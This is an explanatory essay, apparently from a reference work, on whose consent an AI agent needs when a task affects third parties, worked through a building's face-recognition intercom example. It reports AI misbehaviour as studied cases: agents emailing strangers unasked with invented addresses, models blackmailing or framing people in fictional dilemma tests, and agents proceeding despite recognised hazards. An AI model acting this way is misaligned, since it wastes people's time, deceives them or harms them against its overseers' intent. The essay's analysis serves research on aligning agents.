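If a person has no representative and the agent can't reach them, it may assume they would agree. One form of this assumption is presumed consent, which treats a person as having actually agreed without saying so. England has used it for organ donation since 2020, so most adults there count as willing donors unless they opt out. A courier who walks up a garden path to the front door relies on a similar presumption, which a sign on the gate can cancel. Presumed consent is reasonable only if people know about the practice and can easily object, so an unanswered email isn't enough to justify it.

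Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give if they were, for example, awake or better informed. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent for a transfusion, but here it seems enough that the patient would have given it.

The obvious objection is that hypothetical consent isn't actual consent. Consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different. Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to live, and her wish to live already justifies it.

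Enoch replies that actual consent matters for two reasons, and that hypothetical consent can serve one of them, which is to protect people from treatment that goes against their deepest commitments. Suppose the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who would have refused the transfusion on principle. Her doctor may think her beliefs are false but still has a reason to respect them, because they are central to who she is. This also answers the objection that only the patient's reasons count and her hypothetical refusal adds nothing, since the doctor has reason to respect that refusal whether or not Christian Science is true.

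Consent also gives people the final say over certain matters, which Enoch calls sovereignty. In his example, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but how much salt he eats is his decision. She can't justify her refusal by saying that he would agree if he thought about it properly. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent does not count as consent where sovereignty is at stake.

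He also mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Even though you are right that the colleague would agree, taking the book still wrongs him. The neighbour's wall is similar. She might say yes immediately, but it is her wall, so the agent has to ask her.

Some emergencies can justify acting before she can be asked. Suppose she is on a plane when a pipe bursts in her house. A plumber who goes in to turn off the water enters her property without permission, but waiting would damage what her right protects, and she almost certainly wants the water turned off. An agent could reasonably send the plumber and tell her as soon as she lands. The manager's Monday deadline is not an emergency for her, so it doesn't justify drilling while she is away.

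If the agent can't identify the people affected, it can at least ask others in the same position. For example, a few regular couriers could explain what bothers them about a camera. Their answers might improve the plan, but these couriers couldn't give permission for the other couriers.

### Rivers, animals and future people

While American courts were considering whether a conservation group could sue over a planned ski resort, Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) proposed giving legal rights to natural objects such as rivers, which cannot be asked what they want. Stone argued that the law already treats corporations and ships as having rights, according to USC Gould, the law school where he taught. Under his proposal, a court would appoint a guardian for a natural object, much as it does for an incapacitated adult (Marotta, 2012, *Stone, Trees, and Standing*). The guardian could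 sue in the object's name to stop a harmful development or recover damages.

The Supreme Court ruled against the conservation group, the Sierra Club, by four votes to three. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in dissent. One objection to guardians is that they may advance their own preferences in the river's name. Unlike a company's owners, a river can't complain about or dismiss the people who act for it, so a guardian needs a defined task and a supervisor.

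New Zealand did something similar in 2017, when its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians to speak for it. The government nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. The law also transferred the government's parts of the riverbed to the river and created a NZ$30 million fund for its health. The values set out in the law have guided the rebuilding of the port at Whanganui, in which local Māori are partners. But the law left existing private rights and water permits in place, and the guardians cannot veto them, so a hydroelectric scheme can still divert water from the headwaters under permits that run until 2039.

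*Should trees have standing?* (Stone, 2010) extends the idea to a guardian for future generations. Such a guardian can't use substituted judgment, because future people have no past wishes to consult. The guardian can only defend interests that almost anyone will have, such as clean water. Animals have present interests, and a vet may understand them better than the owner does. An owner can authorise an operation on a dog but can't make cruelty to it acceptable. For an agent, a guardian's answer is therefore usually closer to consultation than to consent, unless the law gives the guardian the power to refuse.

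### Consent from another agent

The neighbour may soon have her own AI agent that answers her messages. If the cooperative's agent asks for permission to drill and her agent replies "yes", has she consented?

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, says that under European law the person who consents is always a human, and the agent is only a means of expressing that person's will. The agent's answer binds the user only if it falls within a valid mandate, except in cases of apparent authority.

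So whether she consented depends on what she told her agent. If she read the request and told the agent to accept, it merely delivered her answer. If she had instructed it to let any insured builder make small holes in the outside wall, she made the decision in advance and the agent applied it. Both seem to be real consent, provided she understood what she was allowing. But if she only told the agent to handle her post, a "yes" to drilling is hypothetical consent given in her name, because the agent is guessing what she would want.

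The asking agent can't see those instructions, so it needs proof. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), often called eIDAS 2, provides for digital identity wallets. A wallet can carry electronic attestations, which are statements about a person that others can check. Rida's example is a statement that X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y. An attestation for the wall would have to say more than that, and the asking agent would need to check several things:

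- A trusted issuer signed the attestation, and it has not expired or been revoked.
- It names the wall's owner and the particular agent that is replying.
- It covers permission for building work, and this hole is within its limits.
- The reply really comes from that agent and refers to the same plan.

Authority to spend money would not be enough, just as a housekeeper with her employer's credit card cannot consent to the employer's surgery. For a serious or irreversible step, the asking agent should ask the neighbour herself to confirm, even if the attestation appears to cover it.

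The European system isn't ready for all of this. Izertis, a technology company, reports that whether an agent could hold a mandate under eIDAS 2 or would only be an intermediary is still under discussion. WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from a European wallet pilot, and the think tank CEPS (2026) both call for trusted identities for agents. Until the rules are settled, an agent could treat another agent's "no" as a refusal and its unproven "yes" as a reason to contact the owner. As with forged emails, a mistaken "no" usually causes only a delay.

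### Predicted answers

Predicting people's answers would be much quicker than collecting them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicts whether users will let an agent share their data. They surveyed 205 people and trained the system on the decisions of 181 of them. It predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, although always predicting "share" would have been right about 69 percent of the time. In 15.2 percent of the cases where users had refused a request, the system predicted that they would share.

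An error rate like that adds up quickly. If ten of sixty residents would refuse to give the cooperative their photographs, and the system made independent errors at the same rate, the chance that it would turn at least one refusal into a permission is

1 − 0.848¹⁰ ≈ 0.81.

Wu and colleagues raised the accuracy to 94.4 percent by using only confident predictions, but these covered about a quarter of the requests. They accept that users may have to decide the rest themselves.

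Attempts to simulate whole individuals have had varying success. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions and had it answer new ones as that person. Over 164 outcomes, the average correlation with the real person's answers was only about 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 without any information about the person. The correlation matters more for consent because it reflects whether the model can tell people apart, and an agent needs to know whether a particular neighbour objects, not how neighbours feel on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

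Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results with two-hour interviews and surveys of 1,052 Americans. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8 percent of people's answers to a social survey, compared with 59.3 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The extra information didn't improve predictions of what people did in games with real money. People gave the same survey answer two weeks later only 79.5 percent of the time, so even a perfect record of someone's earlier answers would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

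The case for prediction is strongest in medicine, when the patient can't answer. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation. Its predictions were right up to 70.6 percent of the time, more often than those of their partners. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train language models on a patient's own writing. They admit that nobody can confirm such a prediction with the patient, and that even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the writing contains evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read it directly, and if it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want.

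Better models will probably reduce these errors, but even an accurate prediction is not permission. The prediction about the colleague's book was already correct, and the agent still needed to ask. Asking also tells people about the plan and lets them set conditions, or refuse for a reason that appears in no data about them. The neighbour, for example, might agree to the hole if the builder comes after her baby's nap.

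In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies supported using predictions, but proxies wanted to control how treatment decisions were made. A similar arrangement makes sense for agents. An agent can use predictions to drop a plan that people would hate or to decide whom to approach first, but it still has to ask the person who has the right to refuse if that person can be reached.

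## What do the different tests say about one action?

The tests from the earlier sections give different results for almost everyone the cooperative's face-recognition intercom affects. The table applies each test to the residents, the couriers and visitors, the neighbour who owns the wall, and the supplier who would lose the contract. For the affectedness test, it uses Lagerspetz's weaker version, which gives affected people a right to be heard. A court hearing counts as consultation because people can argue there but can't decide the outcome.

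| Test | May refuse | Consulted | Told | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectedness | Nobody alone | Residents, neighbour, supplier, regular couriers | Occasional visitors | People the intercom hardly affects |
| Claim over body, property or data | Neighbour (wall); residents, couriers and visitors (face data) | Nobody | Nobody | Supplier, unless its contract rules out leaving early |
| Court test | Nobody, unless they also win the case | Neighbour, residents, couriers, visitors; supplier about its contract | Nobody | Supplier about privacy; people who merely dislike face recognition |
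| Environmental scoping | Nobody | Everyone with an interest, including the supplier | The same people, with reasons | People with no interest |
| Bystander test | Residents who enrol; neighbour | Nobody | Couriers and visitors | Supplier |
| Present agent permissions | The manager | Nobody else | Nobody else | Residents, couriers, visitors, neighbour, supplier |

An agent with today's permissions could finish the job after asking only the manager. Its developer's guidelines might lead it to weigh other people's interests, but no step would require it to contact them. Under every other test, at least some of these people would have a say.

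### The neighbour and the supplier

The neighbour has the stronger position under most of the tests, even though she loses only a little brick and the supplier may lose thousands of dollars a year. She can refuse under the claim test because the wall is hers, and under the bystander test because the installation uses her wall. The hole would probably be too small to count under environmental scoping, but that doesn't give the cooperative permission to drill.

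The neighbour may also have a claim unrelated to the drilling. In *Video devices & data protection* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says that a bookshop using cameras to deter vandals should generally film only its own premises. If the cooperative's camera would also film the neighbour's front steps, she has a reason to object even if the installer never touches her wall, and an agent that asked her only about the hole would miss it.

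The supplier gets a hearing under affectedness and environmental scoping because both count any serious stake. The other tests are narrower, and they seem right here, because the supplier is losing income from a customer who was free to leave. The agent owes the supplier whatever notice the contract promises. A small firm that depends on this one building might deserve an earlier warning, as Toscanini's musicians arguably did, but it still couldn't block the change. The cooperative may also want to ask the supplier for a better offer, but for its own benefit.

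### The residents' faces

If being affected were the only test, the residents could vote on the camera, and the majority would bind the rest. Under the claim test, each resident decides about their own face. The two tests conflict only if the agent treats the installation as a single decision. The board can choose the entry system for the shared door, and each resident can decide about their own face template.

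New York City Council's *Tenant Data Privacy* (2021), a law on digital entry systems, makes a similar division. It lets a landlord store a tenant's face data for such a system only if the tenant has expressly agreed, in writing or through an app. For a child, a parent or guardian must authorise it in writing. The law doesn't let a vote by the other tenants replace either form of consent. It also bars landlords from requiring tenants to use the system to enter their own flats, though its wording doesn't clearly cover the building's front door.

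A newer bill, New York City Council's *Limiting the use of facial recognition technology in residential buildings* (2026), would go further and prohibit landlords from using biometric technology that identifies tenants or their guests. Its summary mentions no exception for people who agree. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this would make the entitlement inalienable, so an agent that collected sixty signatures would still have no permission. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that a 42-storey tower in Manhattan was already advertising entry by facial recognition, and that critics fear such data could reach immigration officers or hackers. The bill was still in committee.

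### Couriers and visitors

European rules treat filming a courier very differently from recognising one. For ordinary video, the EDPB expects most private operators to rely on a legitimate interest, meaning a real need that the rights of the people filmed do not outweigh. Operators must put up a sign that people can read before entering the area. Consent is rarely a workable basis because everyone on the recording would have to give it.

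Face recognition often requires explicit consent. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel whose camera alerts the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the system has to scan the other guests to find them, so the hotel needs those guests' consent too. By the same reasoning, comparing every courier's face with the residents' templates would require the couriers' consent in the EU, even if the camera stored nothing about them.

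New York's law seems to give the couriers less protection. Its consent rule covers the stored data that the system checks people against, so a courier the system scans but never enrols apparently has no right to refuse.

The bystander test doesn't settle the matter either. The camera would let residents in just as well if no courier ever came, which is why the table lists couriers as bystanders. But when a courier does come, the camera measures his face to keep the door shut, which is arguably a use of his face. A defender of the camera could reply that a human porter also compares every face with the ones he remembers, and nobody asks couriers to consent to that. However, nobody can copy or search a porter's memory, while the cooperative could start keeping the couriers' templates by changing one setting.

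The European rule therefore seems better, but the agent doesn't have to prove that it is. European guidance on entry systems recommends letting people start the facial recognition themselves, for example by pressing a button, and always offering an alternative such as a key. Couriers could then ring an ordinary bell, and the camera would never measure their faces.

### An ordered procedure

The following procedure is this reference's synthesis of the tests:

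1. List the effects of the whole job, including steps that contractors or other agents will carry out.
2. For each effect, find whose body, property, private information or promise it touches.
3. Ask whether the action uses that person or something of theirs, or affects them only incidentally.
4. Weigh how probable and severe any harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it.
5. Choose the degree of say that the person should have.
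6. Find out who may answer, and check their authority.
7. If that person refuses, redesign the action or leave that part of it out.

The fifth step depends on the three before it. If the action would certainly interfere with someone's claim, or would use them, they may refuse however small the harm is, unless the law allows the action without their agreement. If it only risks such interference as a side effect, the agent has to judge whether the risk is reasonable and lawful. A small risk may call for a warning or a precaution. If the danger is serious and falls on a few identifiable people, the agent should ask them and accept a refusal, as Eyal recommends for the partners of people in HIV trials. If the risk is unreasonable, the agent should not act. If an effect involves no one's claim, the agent should consult or notify the people affected when the effect is significant, and need do nothing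 when it is trivial.

The agent looks for claims before it weighs harms, so the neighbour stays on its list even though the hole is small. Severity still affects how carefully the agent asks. A text message may be enough for borrowing a ladder, but a permanent change to someone's house needs a written answer and a check that the answer came from the owner.

For the intercom, the procedure gives these results:

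| Effect | Degree of say | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| A new entry system for the shared door | The board decides, after consulting the residents | The board |
| Storing a resident's face template | Right to refuse | The resident, or a parent for a young child |
| Measuring a courier's or visitor's face | Right to refuse | Each person, at the door |
| Drilling into the adjoining wall | Right to refuse | The neighbour |
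| Filming the entrance without recognition | Notice beforehand | No answer needed |
| Ending the old contract | The notice in the contract | The supplier, only if the contract requires its agreement |

Two careful agents could still disagree about some rows. For example, one might conclude that a template kept for half a second doesn't touch a courier's private information. The procedure would at least show them where they disagree.

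### Redesign instead of unanimity

If all sixty residents must agree to face recognition, the plan will probably fail, even if each has an independent 98 percent chance of agreeing. The cooperative could instead give a key fob to anyone who objects and have the camera scan only people who press its button. On average, 1.2 residents will want a fob, and the chance that more than four will is below 1 percent. The cooperative can then go ahead with a few fobs, and every resident keeps the right to refuse.

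The University of Kentucky began testing a similar arrangement in the autumn of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Voluntary Until It Is Not* (2026) reports that students in two residence halls can open the door with their face, but that enrolling is voluntary and their cards and phones still work. The article also raises the question of what students will come to regard as normal at other doors. A university or cooperative could officially keep the alternative while making it steadily less convenient, so the fob should work at the same door, at no extra charge and without a wait.

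Some residents may object to the fob too, because it can record when they come home. New York's law covers radio fobs as well as cameras, and generally requires landlords to destroy the record of each entry within 90 days. A metal key would satisfy even these residents.

Another possible redesign would keep each template on the resident's own phone. Lexgo describes a proposed exemption in EU law for biometric checks in which the data and the means of verification both stay under the person's sole control. The exemption was not yet law in the autumn of 2026. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but negotiations with the other EU institutions were still ahead, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

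The neighbour's refusal may be just as easy to accommodate if the installer can mount the camera on the cooperative's own door frame. The agent should propose such changes to the manager rather than make them without asking, since they may cost money or sacrifice something the board wanted. If the manager rejects every redesign, the agent must not have the camera mounted on the wall.

### Hold-outs

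A hold-out uses a right to refuse as leverage for a better deal. Suppose the neighbour would mind the hole about as much as losing $50, but she knows the installer is coming on Monday and asks for $5,000. If mounting the camera on the door frame would cost the cooperative $300 more, it has no reason to pay her more than $300. The agent should look for an alternative before it asks for consent, because the cost of that alternative limits how much a hold-out can get.

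The problem gets worse when a plan needs many permissions. If a plan worth $10,000 needs ten people's consent and each demands $1,500, the plan will fail, although each person may think their own demand modest. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) studied a related problem in Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Heller defines an anticommons as a scarce resource from which several owners can exclude each other, so that nobody can use it effectively. This is the reverse of a commons, which people overuse because nobody can exclude anyone. Heller adds that collecting scattered exclusion rights can be "brutal and slow".

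Giving everyone affected a veto would create an anticommons, in which so many people could block even everyday actions that few would go ahead. The procedure avoids this by limiting vetoes to people with existing claims, and redesigning the action avoids many of the remaining vetoes. But some projects have no alternative design. A cable may have to cross twelve people's gardens, and one owner may ask for a fortune. A legislature can allow the cable in return for compensation, but an agent can't give itself that power. Without such a law the project fails, and the objection that vetoes can block worthwhile projects still holds.

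The agent also shouldn't punish or override people it suspects of holding out. It can't tell whether the wall's owner is bluffing when she asks for $5,000 or how much the wall is worth to her, and her right to refuse lets her set a price without explaining it.

### Confidential plans

Asking for consent can reveal things the principal wants to keep private. An agent that asks about drilling discloses that the cooperative plans to install something, and a company that asks a landowner about access may reveal where it intends to build.

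The principal can limit what the agent discloses. The neighbour needs to know what will go into her wall, when the work will happen and what the camera will film, because any of these could change her answer. She doesn't need to know the price or who else submitted a bid. The agent could also ask her to promise confidentiality before it gives her the details. If the cooperative withholds something that might change her mind, her consent would not be informed, so the cooperative has to either tell her or leave her wall alone.

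Secrecy is a better reason for limiting consultation. The cooperative doesn't have to tell its current supplier about the plan while it is still comparing prices, and it can wait to consult the residents until the board has discussed a security problem in private. A need for secrecy can therefore override some duties to consult or give notice, at least for a while, but it doesn't remove the need for consent, because it doesn't give a principal any rights over other people's property.

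### Pressure on the person asked

A request can put pressure on someone, especially if it comes from an institution that has power over them. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school for using face recognition to track attendance in one class. Mondaq reports that the school relied on consent, but the authority ruled it invalid because of the clear imbalance between the school and its students.

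The residents own the cooperative, so most of them are in a stronger position than those students, though a resident who owes it money might not feel that way. Couriers have even less freedom, since refusing a scan could mean failing to deliver a parcel. A sign saying that anyone who approaches the door consents to face recognition would not solve this, because a courier can't reasonably avoid the door.

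The agent can reduce the pressure by making refusal easy. Everyone would get a key, and only people who wanted face entry would sign up. The agent wouldn't ask for reasons, send repeated reminders or publish a list of who had declined. The resident whose sister is hiding from a violent husband could then say no without telling the building why.

This reply works when people have a real alternative, but not when they depend on the principal so heavily that any request sounds like an order, as when an employer who controls a worker's shifts for next month asks to use the worker's face. Asking more politely doesn't help much in that case, so the agent should choose a design that doesn't need the worker's consent.

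### The cost of asking

Requests also take up the time of people who never asked to hear from an agent. This happened quickly in December 2025 in AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives agents computers and email accounts and lets them pursue goals with little supervision. The agents' goal for the week of Christmas was to do random acts of kindness.

According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to developers and educators, and changed their approach after two recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one case from the project's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a software change. It then emailed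 him to thank him for his work and recorded the email as its third act of kindness that day, but Pike was furious about it.

Willison adds that other agents in the project had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. If 300 messages reach real people and each takes two minutes to read, they use up ten hours of other people's time, with almost no effort from the sender. The AI Village emails didn't ask for consent, but a request for consent would have taken longer to handle, since the recipient has to think about an answer.

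Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but the organisers still told the agents to stop sending unsolicited ones. They later gave the agents a tool for requesting approval before contacting strangers. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary written by an AI model, reports that a bug lost all of the first day's requests.

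Willison thinks only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. Human review is sensible for an agent's first message to someone, since it can catch invented facts and pointless thanks. But if the manager reviews a request to the neighbour and decides not to send it, the agent still can't drill.

An agent can't get permission before every first message, because asking for permission is itself a message. Some uninvited messages must therefore be acceptable. The neighbour has good reason to want a message about her wall, because otherwise she would find a hole in it without warning. Pike had no such reason to want to hear from an agent that was looking for someone to thank.

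The procedure limits the burden of consent requests by having the agent ask only people whose claims the action affects. The agent should cover the whole plan in one message, say whom it works for and make refusing as easy as agreeing. If it gets no reply after one reminder, it should assume it doesn't have consent and try to redesign the plan. These limits answer most of the objection for a single agent, but a person whose wall or data thousands of agents want to use may also need a public notice or their own agent to refuse the requests.

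### Emergencies

Sometimes waiting for an answer would cause the harm the agent is trying to prevent. The burst pipe in an absent neighbour's house was an easy case, because turning off the water protected her own property. Using one person's property to save someone else is harder to justify.

A Minnesota court decided such a case in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910). During a violent storm, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock after unloading, and the waves drove it against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay for the damage. In effect, the dock owner could not veto the use of the dock during the emergency, but was entitled to compensation.

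An agent could follow the same approach under strict conditions. Serious harm must be imminent, and the agent must have no time to reach the owner or someone who can answer for them. It should take the smallest step that prevents the harm, tell the owner immediately, and make sure its principal pays for any damage. If the cooperative's front door won't lock at midnight, the agent may send a locksmith. It may not use the broken lock as a reason to start face recognition, since an ordinary lock would keep the residents just as safe until morning.

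An emergency also doesn't cancel someone's earlier refusal about their own body. If a competent patient has refused a blood transfusion, doctors can't wait until the patient is unconscious and then act as if there had been no refusal. Refusals about property are different, and even a neighbour who refused the drilling last week couldn't reasonably complain if people escaping a fire climbed over her wall.

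Principals may also create the urgency themselves. If the agent books the installer for Monday before it writes to the neighbour, it can't argue that there was no time to ask. A harder problem arises when an agent mistakes a deadline for an emergency or believes a false report of danger. Notice and compensation reduce the harm from such mistakes, but they can't repair every injury. Before taking a step that nobody could reverse, the agent should therefore contact a human who can check whether the danger is real, unless even that delay would probably lead to a death.

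## Can a model be trained to recognise whose consent it needs?

A developer can write the seven-step procedure into an agent's instructions, but the agent will still face tasks the developer didn't anticipate. Developers usually try to train a model to use good judgement in such cases, by showing it good examples or rewarding it when it acts well. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to train an agent to seek consent from people other than its user. The closest work trains models to ask their users better questions, protect private information or behave well in ethical dilemmas.

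### Four parts of the skill

An agent has to notice the people its action affects, judge what claims they have, decide how much say each should have, and wait for an answer from anyone entitled to refuse. A model can do one of these well and another badly, so a developer needs to know which one the model does badly before choosing how to train it.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its tasks contain everyday hazards, such as an allergy or a drug interaction, that an agent can detect only by combining two harmless-looking facts. Agents recognised the danger to a person and went ahead anyway, so more practice at spotting hazards would not have fixed the problem.

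An agent could also ask the right person too late. If it writes to the neighbour after the installer has started drilling, the wall will already be damaged by the time she can refuse.

Existing work covers judging claims least. *DelegationBench* (2026) has models decide whether to act, ask for authorisation, request missing information or refuse, but it measures authorisation only by the user's instruction. A model trained to do well on it would learn to check with the cooperative's manager before drilling into the wall, but not to consider whether the neighbour has a claim.

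### Scenarios that differ in one fact

One way to train each part separately is to write pairs of scenarios that differ in only one fact. Suppose the manager tells an agent to free up space on the cooperative's shared drive by emptying a folder of photographs.

| Part of the skill | First version | Second version | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Only the manager has ever opened the folder | A resident opened it yesterday | The agent finds out why the resident uses it |
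| Judging claims | The manager took the photographs | A resident took them and stored them there with permission | The agent needs the resident's consent to delete them |
| Choosing the degree of say | The agent will move the resident's photographs to another folder | It will delete the only copies | Notice is enough for the move, but the resident may refuse the deletion |
| Waiting | The resident has agreed to the deletion | The resident has not replied | The agent deletes the photographs only in the first version |

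A model that always asks, or that relies on a superficial cue such as the word "private" in the folder's name, will treat both versions alike and get one of them wrong. Always asking earns half marks on the ownership pairs if the developer scores each scenario separately, but nothing if the developer gives credit only when both answers are right. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that two existing safety benchmarks use pairs in this way, matching each harmful request with a harmless one so that a model can't look safe by refusing everything.

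The training data also needs pairs in which a fact changes but the answer doesn't. The resident might be polite in one version and rude in the other, or the folder might take up 2 gigabytes in one and 20 in the other. Without these pairs, the model could learn to change its answer whenever any fact changes.

### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many courses of action and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add a term for how well other people can do afterwards. When the agent finishes, its reward is

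α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward for its last step, and s′ is the state it leaves the world in. Each V is a guess about how well someone else could do starting from that state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The sum is therefore how well other people can be expected to do from there. The factor γ discounts later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. If α₂ is zero, the agent is completely selfish. At each earlier step, the agent receives only its ordinary reward for that step, multiplied by α₁.

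A variant of the formula covers agents that work at the same time, and adds α₂ times the other agent's reward at every step. The paper tests it in a simulated workshop where two agents each have to make a box and share the only key to the factory. If the first agent walks off with the key, it scores −24 and the other scores −123, because the other can't finish. If the first agent returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning the key costs the first agent 1 point and saves the other 90, so with α₁ at 1 it does so when

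90 · α₂ > 1, or α₂ > 0.011.

Even a very small amount of caring is therefore enough to prevent a large harm that an agent can avoid with little loss to itself. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which loses it 8 points and saves the other 8. When the agents worked one after the other, a high α₂ made the first agent carry wood and a hammer to the factory for its successor, sometimes giving up more reward than the successor would have by fetching them itself. The total reward was highest at a middle value of α₂.

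Another example in the paper shows why this is not yet respect for consent. One agent owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. A second agent cuts through the garden if it gives the owner no weight, and walks around it if its coefficient is 1. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence without asking the owner whether she wants one, and the fence also forces a third agent to take the longer path.

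The formula rewards good effects, but a right to refuse depends on claims, so the formula would get the intercom case wrong in two ways. If the current supplier would lose more than the cooperative would gain, the agent might keep the old contract, although the supplier has no right to the cooperative's custom. If the neighbour would lose $50 and the residents would gain thousands, the agent would drill without her consent. Giving the neighbour more weight would only increase the gain needed for the agent to ignore her. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that authorisation cannot be merely a soft penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. In its framework, an agent may not act on the outside world while authorisation is unknown, but it may still ask.

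A weighted reward could be more useful for teaching an agent to notice people, because an agent that loses points when others end up worse off has a reason to find out who they are. But Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to estimate other people's prospects realistically, or how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. In some versions, the agent can also avoid the penalty for harming others by never finishing its task. They ran their experiments in small grid worlds, which are far simpler than an apartment building. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests language models on a similar choice, whether to use fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions, but it doesn't train them to do so.

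### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each test gave a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant did the right thing, but this reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then had the model write new answers with an instruction to think about its ethical obligations, and removed that instruction before training on the answers. The assistant again did the right thing in every example, but now it usually explained why. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3 percent, so most of the improvement came from the explanations.

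Conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice worked even better as training data. A model trained on three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

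These results suggest that a developer should train on more than examples of agents dealing with files and walls. Other examples could show the model advising a user who wants to lend out a flatmate's bicycle or publish a friend's letters, and explaining why the flatmate and the friend have a right to refuse but a rival shopkeeper does not. A model that has learned why the bicycle's owner must agree has a better chance of handling a case that no example covered, such as one involving a stored blood sample.

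However, blackmail is obviously wrong to anyone who thinks about it, and the tests measure whether a model resists a temptation it has already recognised. An agent that arranges for someone to drill into the neighbour's wall may never have considered who owns the wall. Good reasons about ownership won't help it unless it also learns to check who the owner is. The reasons must also be the right ones. Claude's constitution treats consent as one consideration to weigh among others, so rewriting answers to fit it could teach the model that other considerations can outweigh the neighbour's refusal. The developer would first need a text that sets out which claims carry a right to refuse.

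It is also unclear how far such training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

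*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that one of the ten was violating people's privacy, which is probably the closest of them to ignoring people's consent.

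The two findings are compatible, because a fix can work on new tests of the same failure without changing a model's character more broadly. So a model trained to protect private information might still not think to ask about a wall. The agents also had public benchmarks to work with for all ten failures, whereas someone would first have to build one for the consent of outsiders.

### Approximating an agreement

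Contractualism holds that an action is right if the people it affects would agree to it in a fair negotiation. An agent can't negotiate with everyone about everything, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that it approximate the agreement as cheaply as the situation allows. It could hold a real negotiation over something new and important, imagine one over something less serious, and follow an established rule in ordinary cases. It should choose the method that gives the highest expected value of

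(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − C,

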